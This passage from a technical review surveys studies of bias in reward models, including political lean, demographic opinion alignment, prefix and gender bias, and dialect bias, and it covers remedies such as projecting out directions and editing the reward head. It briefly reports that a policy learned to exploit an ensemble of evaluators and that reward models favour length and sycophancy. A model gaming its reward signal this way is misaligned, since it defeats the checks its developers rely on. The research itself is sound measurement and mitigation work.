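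In the second experiment, Fulay and colleagues replaced human preference labels with factual ones, training reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used pretrained Pythia models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data came from four sources: questions that tempt language models into falsehoods, claims about entities in Wikipedia, school science questions, and obvious facts generated by language models. The researchers removed the political content they found, which made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. They trained each combination of dataset and model size on five different splits of the data. Average scores still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by more in the larger models.

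Labels about school science can't directly teach a Pythia reward model to prefer one view of labour unions, so the backbone is a good candidate for the link. If its hidden states place left-leaning statements closer to true ones, a head trained to reward truth will also reward left-leaning statements, much as a head trained on accuracy can pick up length. Pythia need not have leaned left already for this to happen. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which pretrained models leaned further right and moved left only after fine-tuning. If that is true of Pythia, the reward models did not simply inherit their backbone's political lean.

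Another possible explanation for the lean is the style of the statements. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair, and its left-leaning versions may have sounded more like statements of fact. The researchers tested a related idea by training a simple model, based only on three-word sequences, on the same true and false statements. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so style could explain the result on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models. But this simple model would miss subtler differences in tone that the Pythia models could detect.

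The political lean also varies by topic. Right-leaning statements about taxes scored higher than left-leaning ones in both groups of reward models, and right-leaning statements about the death penalty also scored higher in the truth-trained group. Left-leaning statements did best on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions. Politics and scientific fact overlap on climate, so a reward model that correctly favours true statements might favour one side there without any general political bias.

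The truth experiment uses only Pythia models, so it can isolate the effect of size but not of backbone family. The size effect has two possible explanations. A larger model might have learned a stronger association between truth and left-leaning views. Or it might separate true from false statements more sharply and spread all its scores further apart, which would widen the gap in rewards even if the association were unchanged.

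### Whose opinions reward models match

A broader test of opinions followed in Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, which includes one of the three open reward models from the political study, UltraRM-13B. It covered seven reward models and 493 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Elle scored every answer option, turned the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to one, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. For questions with ordered options, alignment is

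$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ the number of options, and $D$ a distribution over the options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

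The choice of reward model affected the level of alignment most, but the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly with people with more extreme political ideologies. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education.

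This agreement could reflect a bias that all the backbones inherited from similar web text, but it could also follow from how alignment is measured. Suppose a reward model gives all four options the same score, so each has a probability of 25 percent. If one group splits 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent over the options and another splits 50, 30, 10 and 10, the model's alignment is 0.93 with the first group and 0.77 with the second. Any reward model that scores the options nearly alike will therefore match groups with divided opinions best and groups with strong shared opinions worst. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order whatever their backbones.

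This may also be why the result differs so much from the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found. They compared two statements, and even a small but consistent preference can decide which one scores higher, while alignment depends on the whole distribution of answers.

Elle also used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a Muslim or a Christian planted a bomb when the text doesn't give enough information to know. The seven models behaved very differently on these questions. Three of them, all from OpenAssistant, provide the study's closest test of the backbone. The one built on DeBERTa tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, while the two built on Pythia tended to prefer "unknown". But the three are separate releases that also differ in size and training length, so the study can't show that the backbone caused the difference. Across all seven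 models, the backbone, data and method all vary. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt barely changed whose opinions the reward models matched.

### Seven backbones with the same labels

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained seven backbones on the same preference data, which were comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes as the preference labels. They then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of a response and measured how this changed the reward model's choice.

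First they compared two copies of the same response with different prefixes. An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time, and the preference shift is the distance from one half, so its maximum is 0.5. Next they added prefixes to the better and worse responses in ordinary pairs and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, over all combinations of prefixes, including no prefix.

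| Backbone | Accuracy without prefixes (%) | Preference shift, gender | Accuracy change, gender (points) | Preference shift, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 70.6 | 0.44 | 4.2 | 0.32 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 79.5 | 0.48 | 11.0 | 0.48 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.4 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1 | 0.45 | 9.6 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1 | 0.44 | 5.3 | 0.37 |
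| Llama 2 13B | 81.9 | 0.37 | 5.8 | 0.34 |

Adding a short prefix to a response causes a large shift in preferences on every backbone. The reward model on Llama 2 7B chose the response beginning "I am a woman." over the identical one beginning "I am a man." about 90 percent of the time. Adding the favored prefix to only the worse response lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned the bias from the data, because it appears regardless of architecture.

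The seven backbones were pretrained on much of the same web text, so a bias common to all of them could come from pretraining as well as from the labels. With the labels held fixed, the backbone still changes the size of the effect. GPT-J, Falcon, Llama and Llama 2 have 6 or 7 billion parameters and almost the same accuracy without prefixes, yet adding prefixes changes their accuracy by 5.3 to 13.9 points.

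These differences don't follow model family. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, two generations from one developer, are 4.3 points apart, further than Llama 7B is from Falcon. The table has a single value for each backbone, so some of the spread could be due to the random seed. The averages also mix the effect of gender with the effect of having a personal introduction at all. Two of the three gender comparisons set a prefix against no prefix, and a reward model that favors any personal introduction would score high on those without treating men and women differently.

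### Gender-diverse bias in implicit rewards

Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, also held the preference data fixed, but measured implicit rewards rather than the scores of a reward head. They used public Pythia and first-generation Llama models that the developer had trained with DPO on the same three datasets. Some runs started from the pretrained model and others from an instruction-tuned version, labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning) in the table.

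The test used 15,600 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence stigmatizes transgender, nonbinary or other gender-diverse people, for example "Transgender people are unfit for professional work", and the other says the same about a binary gender group. The table shows how often the implicit reward was higher for the sentence about gender-diverse people, where 50 percent means no preference. The correlations measure how closely a model's final choices follow the preferences of its starting model.

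| Backbone | Selected, DPO only (%) | Selected, SFT then DPO (%) | Correlation, DPO only | Correlation, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7 | 50.7 | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6 | 61.0 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Llama 7B | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama 13B | 74.4 | 91.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Both Llama models selected the stigmatizing sentence about gender-diverse people more often than either Pythia model did. At nearly equal size, Llama 7B's rate was 12 points higher than Pythia 6.9B's without SFT and 17 points higher with SFT. The design can therefore separate the effect of the backbone from that of the preference data, although it has one run per condition and doesn't identify which difference between the two families matters.

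An implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so a positive correlation appears only if preference training moves the model further on sentences where it already leaned. Training did this slightly in Llama, but it mostly moved Pythia in the opposite direction. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 percent of the variance, so this effect can explain little of the 74 percent selection rate.

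Razin and colleagues showed that implicit rewards depend heavily on particular words, which suggests a less troubling explanation for part of the result. Preference training may have raised the probability of words such as "transgender" in general, including in sentences that praise transgender people. The Reddit data alone contain 1,043 examples that mention such terms. If so, a change in vocabulary would show up in the test as stigma.

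Training on the same data nearly erased the differences between backbones in the text the models wrote, though their implicit rewards remained far apart. Ovalle and colleagues had the models continue sentences in which a person discloses a gender identity, and used a classifier to measure how often the text was negative about that person. In the pretrained models, the rate was higher for gender-diverse people than for others by 3.9 points in Llama 13B and by 14.7 points in Pythia 2.8B. After SFT and DPO, the gaps in all four models were between 13.1 and 15.5 points, mostly because the less biased models had become worse.

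### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, left out the programming questions, and translated the prompts and responses with rules that speakers of the variety had checked. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 1 to 7 points, with an average drop of 4 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

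Preference datasets probably contain little text in this variety, so the backbone should matter more than usual. But the study can't test this, because its models also differ in size, preference data and type (some use a reward head and others an implicit reward). Three models from the developer of the GRM series, built on Llama, Gemma and Mistral, lost 4, 2 and 1 points, but their training recipes also differ.

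Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in both varieties. All 17 models scored the original responses higher than the translated ones, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 models favoured the African American Language version, some of them negligibly. The two tests are not equivalent, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets and the researchers scored them with an empty prompt. Still, the reversal suggests that some of the large preference in the first test comes from unnatural wording introduced by the translation rules. Speakers had rated the translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A backbone that assigns low probability to awkward text could produce that preference without any bias against the dialect itself.

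## Ways to reduce a bias inherited from the backbone

A developer can try to reduce an inherited bias before preference training by choosing or changing the backbone, during training by changing the preference pairs or combining reward models, or afterwards by editing the reward model. Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference to the backbone but tested only one remedy, adding more preference pairs. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but Qwen still differed from both. The evidence for the other remedies comes from studies of biases whose origin is unknown or mixed.

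### Choosing a backbone by its biases

Developers usually pick a backbone for the accuracy of the reward models built on it. They can also compare candidates on bias by training a small reward model on each, with the same preference pairs and settings, and measuring the biases that matter for the intended use.

A reward model built on one backbone can be more accurate overall but more biased than a model built on another. In tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork's Llama 8B reward model scored 89.4 percent on RewardBench 2, and its Qwen 8B model scored 85.4 percent. But the Qwen model switched to a user's wrong answer less often, and on school mathematics with concise solutions it chose the correct solution 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.2 percent for the Llama model. A developer who needs a reward model for mathematics could reasonably choose the Qwen backbone despite its lower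 overall score.

An audit of candidate backbones has to use trained reward models, because some biases appear only after tuning. It also needs several random seeds per backbone, since a difference of a few points may be chance. Comparing next-token probabilities on a word list takes much less compute but covers only the values on the list. Neither method helps with a bias that all the candidates share. The least biased backbone may also be a poor match for the policy, since Malik and colleagues found that a policy improved more with reward models from its own family.

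### Changing the pretraining data

Developers who pretrain their own models can change the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues cite several studies of this approach. Korbak and colleagues found in 2023 that pretraining language models in line with human preferences worked better than aligning them afterwards. Maini and colleagues reported in 2025 that safeguards during pretraining made models less vulnerable to malicious attacks than later training did. They argued that later training has to make a model unlearn harmful patterns, which works poorly. The same year, O'Brien and colleagues and a team at Anthropic showed that filtering the pretraining text reduces the risk from adversarial attacks.

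These results concern the behaviour of language models, so they don't show that the same methods would fix an inherited bias in a reward model. Christian and colleagues list filtering, reweighting and augmenting the data as future work. Filtering suits harmful content that a classifier can recognize and the model doesn't need. But a bias towards communion over agency is probably spread thinly over the whole corpus, and removing every text about family or success would damage the model.

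Reweighting the pretraining text seems to address the bias more directly, but the developer would have to know which texts produce it, if the text is the cause at all. Reweighting also would not remove any bias that comes from instruction tuning.

### Adding pairs that set the bias against quality

A developer who knows the bias can write preference pairs that separate it from answer quality. For a length bias, half of the pairs could set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and the other half a long correct answer against a short wrong one. If every new pair favoured the short answer, the reward model could learn to reward brevity instead.

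Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this remedy as baselines for their own method, BiasReducer. Both further train five finished reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and InternLM2 backbones. One uses a published procedure called RRM to construct extra pairs from the Skywork preference data. The other adds pairs built around seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy.

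They measured accuracy on three benchmarks where style and quality conflict. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. The parts of JudgeBiasBench they used test superficial qualities such as length, assertiveness and sentiment. The table gives the average accuracy of the five reward models in percent.

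| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Extra pairs, RRM | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Extra pairs, seven attributes | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

Extra pairs raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but on Arena-StyleConflict the reward models still scored the longer response higher more than 60 percent of the time. Both kinds of extra pairs also made the InternLM2 model slightly worse. The earlier labels had already shaped these models' hidden states, so the same pairs might work better if a developer mixed them in from the start, on a fresh backbone.

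### Combining reward models from different backbones

The T5 ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs, and averaging reward models from different model families extends that idea. Suppose a Llama reward model scores an answer about personal success 0.5 higher than the raters do, and a Gemma one scores it 0.3 lower. Their average is only 0.1 too high. Averaging would not remove an error that both families share.

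The models' scores also need a common scale before they are averaged. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average gap between preferred and rejected responses of 10.7 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model and 2.8 for Ai2's Llama model, so a plain average would give the Qwen model almost four times as much influence. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed set of responses would largely solve this.

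The main evidence for mixing families comes from the experiments with seeds. The evidence against it is that a policy learned to exploit the average of four evaluators from different families. A mixed ensemble also has to run every member on every response, and at least one member will come from outside the policy's family.

### Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

Correcting a finished reward model avoids retraining it. Fein and colleagues first look for the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to the bias. They collect hidden states for responses that have the property and for matched responses that lack it, average each group, and scale the difference to length one:

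$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\|\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-\|}$$

For length, the two groups are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems. For hedging, they are the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The correction, called null-space projection, subtracts from each new hidden state the part that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along $p$ remains for the reward head to use. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to one another. If the head is linear, the same correction can be written as a change to its weights:

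$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$$

In the earlier example, the hidden state recorded length and accuracy, and the head had weights (2, 1). If $p$ is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1) and the reward depends only on accuracy. But if the backbone also represents the verbose solutions as more accurate, $p$ might be (0.8, 0.6). The new weights are then (0.24, −0.32), and the corrected reward model gives accurate answers lower scores. The two groups therefore have to differ in the biased property and as little else as possible.

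Projecting out a direction works the same way whether the head rewards length because raters liked long answers or because the backbone made length easy for the head to detect. A successful correction is therefore not evidence that the bias came from the backbone. Fein and colleagues did not try the procedure on agency and communion. Christian and colleagues have published the snapshots of their matched Llama and Gemma reward models, so other researchers could check whether projecting out one direction closes the agency and communion gap between them.

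The table shows the results for length and hedging, each before and after its own correction. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after all the corrections together.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is verbose (points) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4 → 88.9 |
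| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4 → 25.6 |

The projection nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging and shrank the effect of length in every model, though only slightly in Skywork's Llama model. Fein and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Their significance test shows only that the loss is smaller than five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

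Position bias was harder to remove from the Llama models. In mathematics questions that listed the possible answers in a sentence, the effect of the correct answer's position fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points in Skywork's Llama model, from 18.2 to 16.2 in Ai2's, and from 7.5 to 2.5 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model. A full-strength correction for overconfidence reduced the correlation between stated confidence and correctness in both Llama models, from 0.35 to 0.13 in one and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the other, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen 8B model. At half strength, the correction did not harm the Llama models. Two Llama models are too few to attribute these differences to the backbone, but a developer can't assume that one strength suits every reward model.

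The length direction, derived from mathematics data, transferred unevenly to the general prompts of RewardBench 2. Removing it lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for Ai2's. Ai2's model penalizes long answers in mathematics and favours them elsewhere, so removing the penalty strengthened its preference for long answers.

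For best-of-64 selection on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 prompts. This reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. With an older correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits one length adjustment over all prompts, the within-prompt figure was 0.12, although that correction removed most of the correlation across pooled prompts. With the new direction, four of the five reward models picked better responses after an adjustment for length, while Ai2's model picked worse ones. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics, average accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model.

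The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Projecting out the direction for agreeing with the user made Ai2's model accept a user's correct suggestion in mathematics 28 percent of the time instead of 96. It also made the model switch to a wrong suggestion more often, 89 percent of the time instead of 76. In most other cases, the rates of accepting wrong and correct suggestions both fell.

The reason may be that the backbone represents agreement with a mistaken user much like agreement with a correct one, so removing one mostly removes the other. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states to tell the two apart. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing.

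Fein and colleagues also argue that a simple projection can't remove a reward model's sensitivity to the styles of particular language models, because the signal is mixed with content and varies by prompt. They base this on another classifier test rather than an attempted correction. After they removed one direction, the classifier's AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, no higher than for length, a bias they consider correctable, so it is still unclear whether projection would work on style.

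### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer (Liu et al., September 2026) changes only the weights of the reward head. Projecting the final hidden state is equivalent to changing a linear head, so both methods perform the same kind of operation. They differ in how they find the direction, how far they move the weights, and how they decide which biases to correct.

Liu and colleagues find directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a limited number of active features. They train it on the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in about 54,000 Skywork pairs, and reserve one feature for each of the seven attributes. Extra training terms push the length feature, for example, to follow differences in word count and to rise when a rewrite lengthens a response. The features correlate with the measured attributes at only 0.55 on average,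 so a feature's name roughly describes what it captures.

The direction $C$ for an attribute is the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's feature, and the edit is

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

The covariance between the new reward and the feature is $(1-\lambda)$ times the old one. It is zero at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 1.5$ it has the opposite sign and half its original size. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$, up to 2, that lowers accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by no more than two points.

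For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies the top edit and the other applies up to four. The selection uses the test responses but not their labels. On two of the three benchmarks, choosing edits for each dataset beat applying the same edit to every dataset. On RM-Bench-Hard, a fixed edit chosen on the Skywork data did slightly better than the single edit that BiasReducer selected.

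With up to four edits, BiasReducer raised the five-model averages by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, and every reward model improved on every benchmark. However, on two of the benchmarks, a reward model can score well by reversing a bias instead of removing it. The shorter response is correct in every Arena-StyleConflict pair, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100 percent. A preference for plain style similarly raises scores on RM-Bench-Hard. For the Qwen reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for length, which turns a preference for long answers into a penalty.

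Liu and colleagues also tested the edited rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the original or the edited version of the Mistral reward model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts. The table gives the answers' quality on a scale of 1 to 10 and the percentage that the judge found needlessly long or sycophantic.

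| Policy | Reward in training | Quality | Needlessly long (%) | Sycophantic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.85 | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 |

The edited reward prevented most of the increase in length for Qwen and reversed it for Llama, with no clear loss of quality. The differences in sycophancy are a few answers out of 100. The Mistral reward model had gained the most from editing on Arena-StyleConflict (36 points), so editing other reward models may help a policy less. The judge counted only unwarranted agreement, so if a policy had also stopped accepting users' valid corrections, this would not be visible in the sycophancy figures. Fein and colleagues found a similar loss in their reward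 models.
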